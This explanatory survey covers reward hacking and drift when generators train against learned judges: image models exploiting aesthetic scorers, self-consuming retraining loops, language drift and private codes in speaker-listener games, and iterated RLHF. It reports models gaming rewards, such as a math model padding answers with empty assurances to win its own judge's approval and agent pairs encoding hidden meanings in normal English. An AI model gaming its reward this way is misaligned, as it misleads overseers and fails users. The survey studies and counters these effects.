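The frozen judge was the LAION aesthetics predictor, which had learned from 176,000 human ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. Most of the highest-rated images in its data were artworks. Black and colleagues trained the generator on prompts naming 45 common animals, and its pictures changed from natural-looking animals to artistic drawings. The average score for the prompt "wolf" rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after the judge had scored 20,000 pictures. These figures need some caution because *Directly Fine-Tuning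 Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) reports a bug in the original code for the aesthetic reward.

The published examples also show this kind of training at its best. Black and colleagues took their examples from the last saved version of each generator before its pictures began to deteriorate. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) likewise shows two older methods just before they collapse. This is a fair way to compare methods, but it hides the deterioration that came with further training. It also means that a person decided by eye when to stop, so human judgment served as an anchor.

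In later work, *Explore or Converge?* (2026) reports that a newer method held up well on other measures while its aesthetic score was below 7, then did somewhat worse on them as training continued. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that by step 780, a generator trained with a different judge was adding people who didn't belong in the picture and drifting toward an animated style.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image generator to score well on HPS, a judge built from people's choices between pictures. The colors became vivid, then unrealistically saturated. Scores from HPS and a separate aesthetic predictor rose, while measures of how well the images matched their prompts fell. Soon after 1,200 training steps, the scores began to collapse.

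The researchers then tested several judges on 202 pairs of pictures. People had labeled one picture in each pair as free of visible faults and the other as having some, such as a duplicated limb. HPS gave the faultless picture the higher score in 53 percent of pairs, and the aesthetic predictor did so in 42 percent, worse than guessing. Training a generator against either judge would therefore do little to prevent extra limbs. Adding a judge designed to detect such faults raised the HPS-trained generator's realism score on a benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

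### A narrower range of styles

Training against an aesthetic judge can also make a generator's images less varied, even when each one still looks good. Chen, Hu and colleagues measured this effect in FLUX, a strong open image generator, in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They trained FLUX against HPS using Flow-GRPO, which Mao and colleagues had used for comparison, and also trained it against a corrected version of HPS.

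To measure style coverage, the researchers prompted each generator for pictures in 27 styles, such as Rococo and Fauvism, then estimated how much of a collection of real paintings the generated pictures could match. They also showed 20 people 80 sets of pictures and asked which of five generators best provided the requested variety.

| Generator | HPS score | Separate aesthetic score | Style coverage | Chosen for variety of style | Chosen for variety of tone |
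|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before training | 0.310 | 6.42 | 0.179 | 18.2% | 26.7% |
| Trained against HPS | 0.367 | 5.89 | 0.044 | 8.6% | 7.7% |
| Trained against corrected HPS | 0.343 | 6.45 | 0.253 | 37.3% | 33.7% |

Training against plain HPS produced the highest HPS and the narrowest range of styles. After 300 steps, the generator made nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people and ignored requests for dark or black-and-white pictures. HPS and the separate aesthetic score are both learned measures of visual appeal, but the aesthetic score fell while HPS rose.

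The correction targets HPS's bias toward smooth, glossy pictures. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score HPS gave a glossy picture. They had a program learn a similar adjustment, froze it, and then trained the generator. In a separate test with 100 prompts, people chose this generator's picture as the best of five in 48.2 percent of cases. But it trained for only 20 steps, compared with 300 for Flow-GRPO, which may explain some of the extra variety in its pictures.

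The usual defense, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, can prevent improvement as well as damage. Mao and colleagues found that such a penalty cut the gain in PickScore from 1.12 points to 0.14, and the pictures still looked worse than those from the researchers' own method.

All these judges stayed frozen while the generator trained, except the renewed judge in Mao and colleagues' own method. The ratings Chen and colleagues collected are good evidence that people notice the lost variety, but they therefore can't show how a judge would behave if it kept learning from the narrower pictures.

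### Retraining on the pictures a judge picks

A generator can also come to match a judge's taste without reinforcement learning. The image service Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, and the user can choose one to enlarge. The dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, and future generators may learn from them. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when this cycle repeats.

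In each round, the generator makes K pictures and the judge picks one, with higher-scoring pictures more likely to win. The next generator learns to imitate the winners. If p_t(x) is the probability that the generator makes picture x in round t, and r(x) is the judge's score, then

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × average of [K × e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + sum of e^r for the K − 1 rivals)]

The average covers all the rivals the picture might meet. It is above 1 for a picture that wins more than its fair share of contests, so that picture becomes more common. When K is very large, the formula becomes

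p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the generator's pictures)

Training for t rounds gives the same result as RLHF with the penalty β set to 1/t. Each further round therefore has the same effect as lowering the penalty for moving away from the generator's starting point.

Ferbach and colleagues also proved that in each round the average of e^r rises by at least

((K − 1)/K) × (variance of e^r) / (highest possible e^r)

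The average score keeps rising as long as some pictures score higher than others. In the end, the generator makes only pictures with the top score, in the same proportions as the first generator made them. If a single style has the top score, all the others disappear. The proof assumes that each new generator imitates the selected pictures perfectly, which no real model does.

### How a small preference compounds

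Suppose 20 percent of a generator's pictures are glossy fantasy art and the rest are plain photographs. The judge scores glossy pictures 0.2 points higher, so it would choose one over a photograph only 55 percent of the time. When K is large, each round multiplies the ratio of glossy pictures to photographs by e^0.2, or about 1.22. In the last column, half of each round's training data comes from a fixed collection of real pictures, 20 percent of them glossy.

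| Round | Glossy share | Chance that two pictures differ in style | Glossy share with half real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 32% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 23.4% | 36% | 21.7% |
| 5 | 40.5% | 48% | 23.6% |
| 10 | 64.9% | 46% | 23.8% |
| 20 | 93.2% | 13% | 23.8% |
| 30 | 99.0% | 2% | 23.8% |

A preference that is barely noticeable in one comparison almost eliminates photographs within 30 rounds. Variety rises at first because the glossy style starts out rare, so an engineer who checked after five rounds would see a better score and more variety. With choices among four pictures, as on Midjourney, the change would be about three-quarters as fast.

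Ferbach and colleagues' calculation, like the proof about self-rewarding models, does not include human approval, although their paper's title refers to human preferences. Even when people choose the pictures, they may be an unusual group. The researchers note that the raters behind one dataset used to select such pictures came mostly from Western, educated and wealthy populations.

The theorem assumes a fixed judge. If the judge also learned from the winners, its preference for glossy images might grow. Suppose the gap in scores started at 0.2 and widened by 0.02 each round. The glossy share would then reach 82 percent after ten rounds instead of 65 percent. The 0.02 figure doesn't come from an experiment, but the example shows how co-training could speed up a shift that happens even with a fixed judge.

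### What real pictures change

With real data in the mix, the update becomes

p_{t+1} = (1/(1 + λ)) × real data + (λ/(1 + λ)) × winning pictures

where λ is the number of winning pictures for each real one. The table uses λ = 1. Real data prevents the collapse but doesn't return the glossy share to 20 percent, and if only a tenth of the data were real, the share would settle at about 62 percent.

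Ferbach and colleagues proved that both effects hold in general. When the process starts from the real data, the average of e^r stays above its original level, and the KL divergence from the real data never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K − 1)). This bound requires λ < 1/(K − 1), so for choices among four pictures (K = 4), more than three-quarters of the data must be real.

Experiments tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, including airplanes. In each of ten rounds, the generator made 50,000 pictures, and a frozen classifier's scores determined which 2,500 to keep. When the score was the probability that a picture showed an airplane, the generator collapsed to making airplanes. When the score was the classifier's confidence in its best guess, for any class, some classes still crowded out others. The classes stayed about equally common when two-thirds of the training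 data were real.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data did not undo the effect of deliberately misleading choices.

### Using two judges

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, show that a generator can keep some variety without real data if two judges with different tastes take turns at random. When each judge gives very low scores to the other's favorites, each style's share of the pictures ends up close to the share of choices made by the judge that favors it. For example, if one judge makes 60 percent of the choices, about 60 percent of the pictures end up in the style it favors.

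The condition about strong dislike is important. In the two-style example, suppose one judge scores glossy pictures higher by d points and the other scores photographs higher by the same amount. If the first judge makes a share q of the choices, the large-K formula gives a final glossy share of

(q × (1 + e^d) − 1) / (e^d − 1)

A result above 1 means glossy pictures take over completely, and a result below 0 means photographs do. With d = 2 and q = 0.6, the glossy share settles at 63 percent. Two judges with mild preferences offer much less protection against collapse than two with strong ones. With d = 0.2, both styles survive only if each judge makes between 45 and 55 percent of the choices, so a 60–40 split leads to collapse to one style.

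A mixture of judges also leaves open whose taste should count. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) studied a cycle in which a company filters a model's outputs and the public then chooses which to share. They proved that no such process can simultaneously preserve variety, give the company and the public equal influence, and make the outcome independent of the starting model.

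## Speaker and listener agents that are reset at intervals

Engineers can also interrupt drift by letting a generator and judge train together for a while, then restoring an earlier copy. The best controlled experiments on such resets concern translation. The generator is a speaker that writes an English sentence, and the judge is a listener that tries to complete a task using it. Both models learn, and some experiments include human participants, but the models are rewarded for communicating successfully, not for writing that people enjoy. Errors are easier to detect in translation than in humor because the English can be compared with human reference translations.

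### A translation game

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) built the game from two small translation models. The first translates French into English, and the second translates that English into German. The researchers trained both models on human translations of talks, then trained them together on captions for 30,000 photographs. The second model learned to produce the correct German from whatever English it received. The first model's reward was the log-probability that the second assigned to the correct German, so the reward did not depend directly on the quality of the English.

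The table shows BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely a translation's word sequences match a human reference.

| Training on captions | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second model only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models, translation reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with image reward | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with language-model reward | 23.60 | 27.67 |
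| Both, with both extra rewards | 24.75 | 28.08 |

With only the translation reward, the German score rose by 8 points while the English score fell by more than half. Researchers call this language drift. One English message about an old man in a black jacket began "a old teaching black watching on the table table", yet the second model still produced the German word for "man". Another pair of models used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 captions, although no training text linked the two words.

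Most of the gain in German did not require drift. Training the second model while the first stayed frozen raised the German score by 6 points.

The two extra rewards came from models that had already learned from human data:

reward = log P(correct German) + a × log P(English sentence) + b × log P(photograph, given the English)

The settings a and b control the weight of each added reward. The language model term rewards plausible English, but a plausible sentence can still mean the wrong thing, and this reward also encouraged the speaker to add stray quotation marks. The last term, visual grounding, rewards a sentence that helps a program pick out the right photograph. By itself it did little to improve the English, but it helped when combined with the language model. The best English score, 26.24, came from using both rewards with a language model trained only on image captions.

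Visual grounding works because neither translator can change what is in the photograph. Jokes have no equivalent fixed reference, since a photograph can be used to check whether a caption is accurate but not whether it is funny.

### Private meanings in ordinary English

A speaker and listener that train together can drift even when every sentence is good English. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020), the speaker in such a pair described one of two similar cartoon scenes so that the listener could pick it out. People then tried to pick the right scene from the same descriptions, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

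| Speaker | Success with its trained partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Learned a code from the game alone | 98% | 50% |
| Learned from human captions, no game | 77% | 78% |
| Learned from captions, then the game | 82% | 62% |
| Learned only which human caption to choose | 88% | 92% |
| Same, with both agents' image networks also learning | 96% | 88% |

In the last two rows, the speaker could use only captions that people had written for the correct scene. In one example it chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. The listener still picked correctly, probably because the pair had come to use the sentence to signal some other feature, such as the hat's color or the picture's brightness. The fall from 92 to 88 percent is small, but it came as the pair's own success rate rose. Checks of grammar and accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

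Lazaridou and colleagues also trained four speakers with a frozen listener. People understood three of them 1 to 6 points better than the versions trained with a learning listener, and the fourth 3 points worse. The frozen listener had first learned from human captions, but the learning listener apparently had not, so freezing may not explain the whole difference.

### Seeded iterated learning

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, used resets to keep the translation game's English intact. They started with a speaker and listener trained on human translations, which they called the students, and repeated this cycle:

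1. Copy both students to make two teachers.
2. Let the teachers play the game together for a set number of steps, updating both to improve the German.
3. Have the teacher speaker translate French sentences, and train the student speaker to imitate its English for a set number of steps.
4. Freeze the student speaker while the student listener learns to translate its English.
5. Discard the teachers and begin the next cycle with the students.

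In the translation game, the three training phases lasted 4,000, 200 and 300 steps. Each new student started from the previous student. When each one started from the original human-trained model instead, the German score soon stopped improving.

They compared resets with replay, which keeps training the speaker on the original human translations during the game. A higher replay weight gives those translations more influence. The last column shows how often a program could use the English to find the right photograph among 20.

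| Training | English | German | Photograph found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 29.39 | 15.68 | 21.9% |
| Game with no safeguard | 14.50 | 27.11 | 9.7% |
| Replay, weight 0.1 | 19.16 | 27.43 | 13.6% |
| Replay, weight 1 | 29.73 | 27.35 | 23.7% |
| Replay, weight 5 | 30.84 | 24.64 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.40 | 28.29 | 21.7% |

Resets produced the best German and kept the English score at its starting level. Replay with a weight of 1 came close and preserved meaning slightly better.

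Twenty-two people also compared pairs of English translations. They chose the reset speaker's English over the unprotected speaker's in 88 percent of comparisons when they could see the French and 86 percent when they could not. They chose it over the original speaker's in 60 percent with the French and 41 percent without, but those two results could be due to chance because each pair of systems had only about 30 comparisons with the French and 60 without. The resets prevented most of the damage, but there is no firm evidence that they made the English better than it was at the start.

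### Does readable English limit performance?

A recent proof seems to conflict with these results. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning and are rewarded only for a correct final answer. They proved that this training doesn't limit how far the reasoning can drift from human language, and that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach.

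The second proof is limited evidence about readability because it measures drift by KL divergence. To reach the maximum reward, a model must put all its probability on one answer, which makes the divergence infinite even if the reasoning is in clear English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a model may need very little drift to perform well in practice. In the translation game, the right safeguards improved both the German and the English.

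The experiments used three small models on school arithmetic. Reinforcement learning made the reasoning of two models, which had to learn a new skill, harder for other models to follow. It did not have this effect on the third, which could already solve many of the problems. For the first two, separate reinforcement learning runs of the same model also had more trouble following each other's reasoning than separate runs trained to imitate written solutions did. Each run had drifted in its own direction, much like isolated populations on Lande's line. Only one model learned in each run and a program checked the answers, so language drift doesn't require co-training.

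### How long each phase should last

Lu and colleagues varied the phase lengths in a simpler game. The speaker describes an object with five properties, using one word for each, and the listener reconstructs the object. Each property has five possible values, which gives 3,125 objects and a fixed dictionary of 25 words. The researchers first taught the agents the correct words for ten objects. The speaker then used the right word about 65 percent of the time.

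A medium-length period of play worked best, whatever the length of the imitation phase. Frequent resets interrupted the teachers before they had learned much about the task, while infrequent resets let the teachers' language drift before the students copied it. The main experiment used 1,000 steps of play and 400 of imitation.

Students also had to imitate their teachers long enough to learn what the teachers had discovered. Even very long imitation did no harm when students copied only the words the teacher chose, but longer imitation made their language worse when they copied the teacher's probabilities for every possible word.

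The resets also had to continue, because even many cycles did not make the agents resistant to drift. In the translation game, the researchers stopped the resets after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued ordinary training. Each time, the English immediately began to deteriorate sharply, while the German kept improving.

### Why imitation might preserve English

The resets used no new human data, so the students must have kept their English for some other reason. Lu and colleagues suggest that students who imitate a teacher briefly learn regular patterns before odd ones. A student that already knows English can quickly learn a teacher's better translation of a common phrase, but it needs more practice to copy a string of repeated words and invented spellings.

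In most cycles, the student's English was more probable under a language model than its teacher's. This fits the explanation, but it would also happen if the student had moved only part of the way toward a drifted teacher. The harm from copying the teacher's full probabilities is also consistent with both explanations.

Partial copying alone would normally slow drift without stopping it. If each teacher drifted by one unit and each student copied a fifth of that, the students would have moved ten units after 50 cycles. The English score instead stayed roughly level, which suggests imitation was also removing some of the drift. The students' English became more probable than the original model's, with an average surprise score of 2.15 compared with 2.49. But the language model that measured this was trained on image captions, and the agents had also been training on captions, so the improvement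 could partly reflect the change of subject.

A better test would give students one teacher that makes random errors and another that always uses "punk" for "child". If the explanation is right, imitation should filter out the random errors but pass on the consistent one. This matters for taste because a generator and judge could drift toward a style that is strange but consistent, and imitation would probably preserve it.

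The theory of iterated learning, in which each learner becomes the next one's teacher, also shows why the starting model matters. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a proof that a chain of ideal Bayesian learners converges to what the learners expected before their first lesson. Suppose there are two possible words for a child, and every new learner starts 80 percent confident that "child" is the right one. Teachers use the word they have adopted 90 percent of the time and the other word 10 percent. Each learner hears its teacher name one child, updates its confidence by Bayes' rule, and adopts one of the two words at random, with the updated probabilities.

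If all the first teachers have adopted "punk", 37 percent of the first students adopt "child". The share rises to 57 percent in the second generation and 77 percent in the fifth, then levels off at 80 percent. The share would also end at 80 percent if all the first teachers had adopted "child". If students instead began 80 percent confident in "punk", the same process would spread the wrong word.

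Lu and colleagues' students are neural networks, which are far from ideal learners, and each continues from the previous student instead of starting with the same expectations. Their protection against drift could therefore weaken over a long run. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) proved that slowly lengthening the lessons can preserve a language indefinitely. Lu and colleagues warn that this may not work for neural networks, which can overfit and copy a teacher's quirks when they train for longer.

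### Adding the original human data

*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up experiment, found weaknesses in both resets and replay. With replay, the English suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps. Giving the human translations more weight delayed the collapse but lowered the German score. With resets, the English did not collapse, but the speaker became worse at predicting what people would write, giving real human translations lower probabilities than it did with replay.

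Combining the methods worked best overall. The teachers trained on human translations while they played, and the students then imitated only the teachers. This avoided the late collapse and gave the highest English score, although replay alone predicted human translations better. Adding human translations directly to the students' training data was less reliable, and the results depended heavily on the proportions. The researchers suspect that mixing two styles of English made the regular patterns harder to learn.

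The collapse under replay began when the game and the human translations started pushing the speaker's weights in opposing directions. The timing doesn't prove the conflict caused the collapse, but the two sources did differ, since the human translations came from talks and the game used captions. Human data can therefore do a poor job of preventing drift when it doesn't resemble what the generator is now writing.

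### Flaws that survive a reset

A reset can undo recent changes, but it can't add knowledge that the starting model never had. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the reference describes a man in a harness climbing a rock wall. The original speaker wrote "a man named after a rock man", and the reset speaker wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". The resets also didn't prevent a new error, in which a woman's "her violin" became "his violin".

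The game can sometimes correct a flaw. The original speaker described men in blue uniforms as wearing black, and the reset speaker got the color right, probably because the listener needed the right color to produce the correct German. In a matter of taste such as humor, a model that writes jokes would get such a correction only if its judge already penalized the flaw.

Repeated imitation can also make a small bias much larger. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes simulations by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik in which small neural networks taught one another the meanings of words like "some" and "most". The networks learned some kinds of meaning slightly more easily, and over 300 generations those kinds almost completely replaced the others in many settings. The same can happen to language models. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites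 a proof that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's original biases if the model learns roughly as a Bayesian would.

A joke writer that began with too strong a preference for puns could therefore have an even stronger one after many resets. As with self-rewarding models, new human ratings could correct this, but keeping an early model's answers as examples to avoid would not.

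## Renewing the judge with human ratings

New human ratings can correct flaws that a reset to an earlier model would leave in place, but they cost money and can go out of date. Engineers have to decide how many ratings to collect and how often to retrain the judge on them. Most of the published evidence comes from general-purpose assistants and school arithmetic, so it may not hold for jokes or stories.

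### Weekly ratings

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes updating an assistant at Anthropic roughly once a week. Crowd workers talked with the current models and chose between two replies at each turn. The researchers added these choices to their existing data and used all of it to train new judges and then new generators for the next week's conversations.

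Reinforcement learning tends to make a generator's output less varied, so each week's comparisons could have covered a narrower range of replies. To limit this, the team used several versions of the generator at once.

Newer comparisons helped even when the total number stayed the same. In a controlled test, one judge learned from about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of replies from early models. A second judge learned from an equally large set, split evenly among the early collection, comparisons of replies that an early judge had selected, and comparisons from the weekly cycle. Crowd workers clearly preferred the generator trained against the second judge. The test shows that it matters which replies people compare, but it doesn't show whether a weekly cycle works better than a monthly one.

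Weekly updates didn't remove the judge–human gap either. Crowd workers' preferences between generators during training did not match what the judges' scores predicted.

Meta used a similar schedule for its chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Meta collected them continually because a judge's accuracy can decline quickly on replies from a newer generator. It trained five successive versions of the generator during the project, so new ratings arrived more often than new generators.

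Meta trained the early versions of its generator on replies that the judge had picked as the best from the previous version. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing lines that rhyme, a skill that is close to a matter of taste. Meta then added the best replies from all earlier versions to the training data and reports that this fixed the problem, though it gives no figures. The judge was receiving new ratings throughout, so fresh ratings alone may not stop a generator from losing a skill.

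Later public accounts give less detail about schedules. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta made weekly updates to the pool of models whose answers people compared, at least for tasks involving images. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' public documents, notes that Meta trained Llama 3's judge on all its preference data after removing pairs with similar answers. Such pairs are noisy, but they may be the most useful for jokes, because changing a word or two can ruin a caption. For Llama 4, released in 2025, the survey found only a vague statement that language models had helped select good prompts and answers.

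Moonshot's reports on Kimi K2 (2025) and K2.5 (2026) describe checkable tasks and written criteria but no schedule for collecting new human ratings. Laboratories may collect ratings every week without publishing the details, so the figures from 2022 and 2023 are a poor guide to what companies do now.

### Old ratings, new ratings and fresh starts

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared several ways of running this kind of cycle. The generator had 410 million parameters and answered general requests. A frozen 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences took the place of human raters, and judges with 70 million parameters learned from its choices. In each of four rounds, the researchers collected comparisons on 1,000 requests, retrained the judge, and then trained the generator for 6,000 steps.

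With only one round, the score from the simulated human fell below zero once the generator's KL divergence from its starting point reached about 200 nats. Further rounds narrowed the gap between the judge and the simulated human, but the results depended heavily on the choices in the table.

| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the judge | Latest round, equal sample from every round, or all rounds | All rounds worked best, and the equal sample was slightly better than the latest round |
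| Judge used to train the generator | Latest judge, or several ways of combining all the judges | Little difference with small judges, but some combinations improved with larger ones |
| Generator's starting point in each round | Original model, latest model, or a mixture of weights | The original model was the most reliable, and the latest model failed to recover from early damage |

Gains flattened after about three rounds, and a small gap remained after four.

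Pooling all the comparisons helps partly because it gives the judge more of them to learn from. By the fourth round, the pooled judge had learned from about four times as many as a judge trained on the latest round alone. The researchers also link their result to earlier evidence that more data makes a judge harder to exploit.

More importantly for taste, the simulated human's preferences never changed, so a comparison from the first round was still valid in the fourth. Real readers may tire of a joke, and a judge trained on years of pooled ratings could keep rewarding it after they do. Pooling is therefore a good default over a few weeks, but the experiment can't show how long a rating of a joke stays useful.

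Restarting the generator may work well here because the judge's growing collection of human ratings keeps the information from earlier rounds. In the translation game, which had no such collection, progress stalled when each student restarted from the original model.

Wolf and colleagues also describe a stable endpoint for such a cycle. A judge is stable if training a generator against it, then retraining the judge on human ratings of the generator's output, would produce the same judge again. This resembles a self-consistent equilibrium, except that human ratings help determine it, so the judge must fit people's choices as well as it can on what the generator actually writes. It could still be wrong about better jokes that the generator never tries. The known proof of steady convergence requires small changes in the judge to cause only small changes in the generator's output, and reinforcement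 learning often violates that condition.

### A few true answers

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested how little outside information a training loop needs. A small model, Qwen3-4B, solved school arithmetic problems and then judged its own answers. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct.

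Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent, although training used no true answers. Up to that point, a judge that changed with the generator and one that stayed frozen gave similar results. When training continued much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to pad its solutions with empty assurances that its answer was the only logical conclusion. Adding three frozen judges from other model families made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.

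The researchers then put the true answer in the judge's prompt for a small share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10 percent of the problems and declined only slightly when they did it for 1 percent.

The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few true answers were enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an empty assurance raises the probability of "Yes" from 90 to 99 percent when the judge lacks the true answer, which adds about 0.1 to the reward. When the judge has the true answer, it might give a wrong solution only a 1 in 10,000 chance of "Yes", which makes the reward about 9 points lower than for a correct solution. If 1 percent of problems have true answers, the average gain and loss almost cancel out. At 10 percent, the loss is about ten times the gain, so the trick lowers the average reward.

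This result may not transfer well to jokes. Engineers can use one correct answer to an arithmetic problem to check every solution the model writes for it, but a rating of one joke is little help in judging the next joke on the same subject. They would therefore have to collect ratings during training, after the generator had written the jokes. The number of ratings might still be manageable. If a run produced 100,000 jokes and five people rated each joke in a 1 percent sample, that would take 5,000 ratings. But people disagree about jokes far more than about arithmetic, so these labels would be much noisier, and nobody knows whether 1 percent would be enough.

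### Real examples in every round

Research on models that train on their own output gives more exact conditions, though it concerns human examples rather than ratings. Rice University's *Breaking MAD* describes three training loops that Richard Baraniuk's team studied. In the first, each new generator learned only from the output of earlier ones. The second combined generated pictures with a fixed set of real ones, and the third also added new real pictures each time. According to the summary in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), only the third loop kept the generators from getting worse.

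Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They proved that a fixed set of real data can be enough if the first model is already good and

λ × (1 + Lε/a) < 1/2

Here λ is the number of generated pictures for each real one, and ε is the distance between the real data and the best imitation this kind of model can produce. Near that best model, the value a measures how sharply the training objective worsens when the weights change, and L limits how much this sharpness varies between similar pictures.

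If the model could imitate the data perfectly, ε would be 0 and the condition would be λ < 1/2, meaning that more than two-thirds of the training data is real. Each round of retraining would then multiply any small remaining error by at most about λ/(1 − λ), which is one third when there is one generated picture for every four real ones. The proof assumes unlimited data, and the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

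In the experiments, generators trained only on their own output always got worse. On small photographs of objects and animals, one type of generator stayed stable even when the training data had as many generated pictures as real ones. On faces, it stayed stable only when there were fewer than half as many generated pictures as real ones.

The two teams may disagree partly because Baraniuk's team retrained each generator from scratch, while Bertrand and colleagues continued training the previous one. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) cites work in which keeping the output of every generation also limited the damage without new real data, although quality still settled below that of the first model.

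A fixed collection of human work can keep a generator close to what people made in the past, but someone has to collect new work or new opinions to find out whether audiences now want something else.

### The toy model with an anchor

The toy generator and judge from the simulated singers can show how the timing of human ratings affects error. Suppose that in each round, human ratings also move the judge 2 percent of the way toward 0, the position people like best. The updates for the generator, g, and the judge, j, become

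new g = g + 0.3 × (j − g)

new j = j + 0.1 × (g − j) − 0.02 × j

The disagreement between the generator and the judge halves in about 1.3 rounds, while the error they share takes about 46 rounds to halve. The generator and judge therefore agree long before human ratings have corrected their shared error.

Engineers could instead collect ratings in batches. Suppose the generator and judge have both settled at 1, and a batch of human data halves the judge's error, moving it to 0.5. The generator is still at 1 and pulls the judge part of the way back, so the pair settles at

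(0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5) / 0.4 = 0.625

Each renewal therefore multiplies the shared error by 0.625, even though it halves the judge's own error. Between renewals, random errors in the judge's updates keep moving the pair. With errors of typical size 0.1, the settled point moves by about 0.075 per round. If V is the average squared error just before a renewal and k is the number of rounds between renewals, then in the long run

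V = 0.625² × V + k × 0.075²

The typical error is the square root of V. The last column of the table gives the generator's lag behind current taste just before a renewal, assuming that human taste moves at a steady speed and that there are no random errors.

| Human ratings | Typical error just before renewal | Delay behind moving taste |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the judge's error every 10 rounds | 0.30 | 27 rounds |
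| Halve the judge's error every 40 rounds | 0.61 | 107 rounds |
| Remove all the judge's error every 40 rounds | 0.49 | 53 rounds |
| Pull the judge 2 percent of the way every round | 0.43 at all times | 70 rounds |

Quadrupling the interval between renewals doubles the judge's typical random error, because independent errors partly cancel out. If taste is changing steadily, the judge also falls four times as far behind, because those changes add up instead of canceling. A long interval therefore does more harm when audiences' taste is changing.

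In this model, frequent partial corrections also work better than rare perfect ones. Halving the judge's error every ten rounds leaves a smaller typical error than removing all of it every 40. This comparison assumes noise-free ratings, but small batches would be noisy. It also assumes that engineers leave the generator unchanged at each renewal. If they restarted it at 0 each time, each halving of the judge's error would multiply the shared error by 0.375 instead of 0.625. This may overstate the benefit of restarting, because the toy generator starts at exactly what people like.

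These intervals can't be converted into weeks or training steps. The calculation helps compare schedules, but using it to choose one would first require measuring the learning speeds and errors of a real generator and judge.

### What human raters reward

Human ratings can also pull a generator toward familiar work. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favor typical text even when it is no better. They describe a judge trained on human choices as giving

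score = true quality + α × log(probability of the text under a base model)

A positive α means that more predictable text gets a higher score. The researchers estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. They got 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure predictability, and both estimates were far above zero.

This evidence is limited because the answers came from a general dataset, not from jokes or fiction. Two equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, so some of the apparent preference for typical text could be a preference for clearer text. The same could be true of the slight preference for predictable stories among Tutone and colleagues' readers.

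If the formula holds, training on such ratings narrows the generator because they accurately measure human taste. Among equally good jokes, reinforcement learning raises each joke's starting probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales the results, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When α equals β, this squares the probabilities, as in the first round of the self-rewarding example with three jokes.

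The effect can build up over repeated renewals, even when people rate new jokes in every round. Suppose engineers use the latest generator as the new reference model each time, and the three jokes remain equally good. After three renewals, the most common joke's share would rise from 50 to 87 percent if raters' sense of what is familiar stayed the same, and to 98 percent if it changed with the generator's output.

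Human preferences may not be the main cause of lost variety, though. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research that traces the loss to preference training and finds that supervised fine-tuning preserves variety. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite other research that identifies supervised fine-tuning as a major source of the loss. If the second account is right, better ratings would not prevent much of the loss, because they are used after supervised fine-tuning.

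Engineers must also decide whose ratings to collect. The crowd workers who compared New Yorker captions preferred an AI model's captions far more often than the magazine's former editor did. In Anthropic's 2022 tests, crowd workers preferred the assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57 percent of the time, although Bai and colleagues cautioned against generalizing from this. Combining ratings from such groups doesn't resolve their disagreement. If crowd workers in the toy model pulled the judge toward 0 and editors pulled it equally hard toward 1, the generator and judge would settle at 0.5, which neither group likes best.

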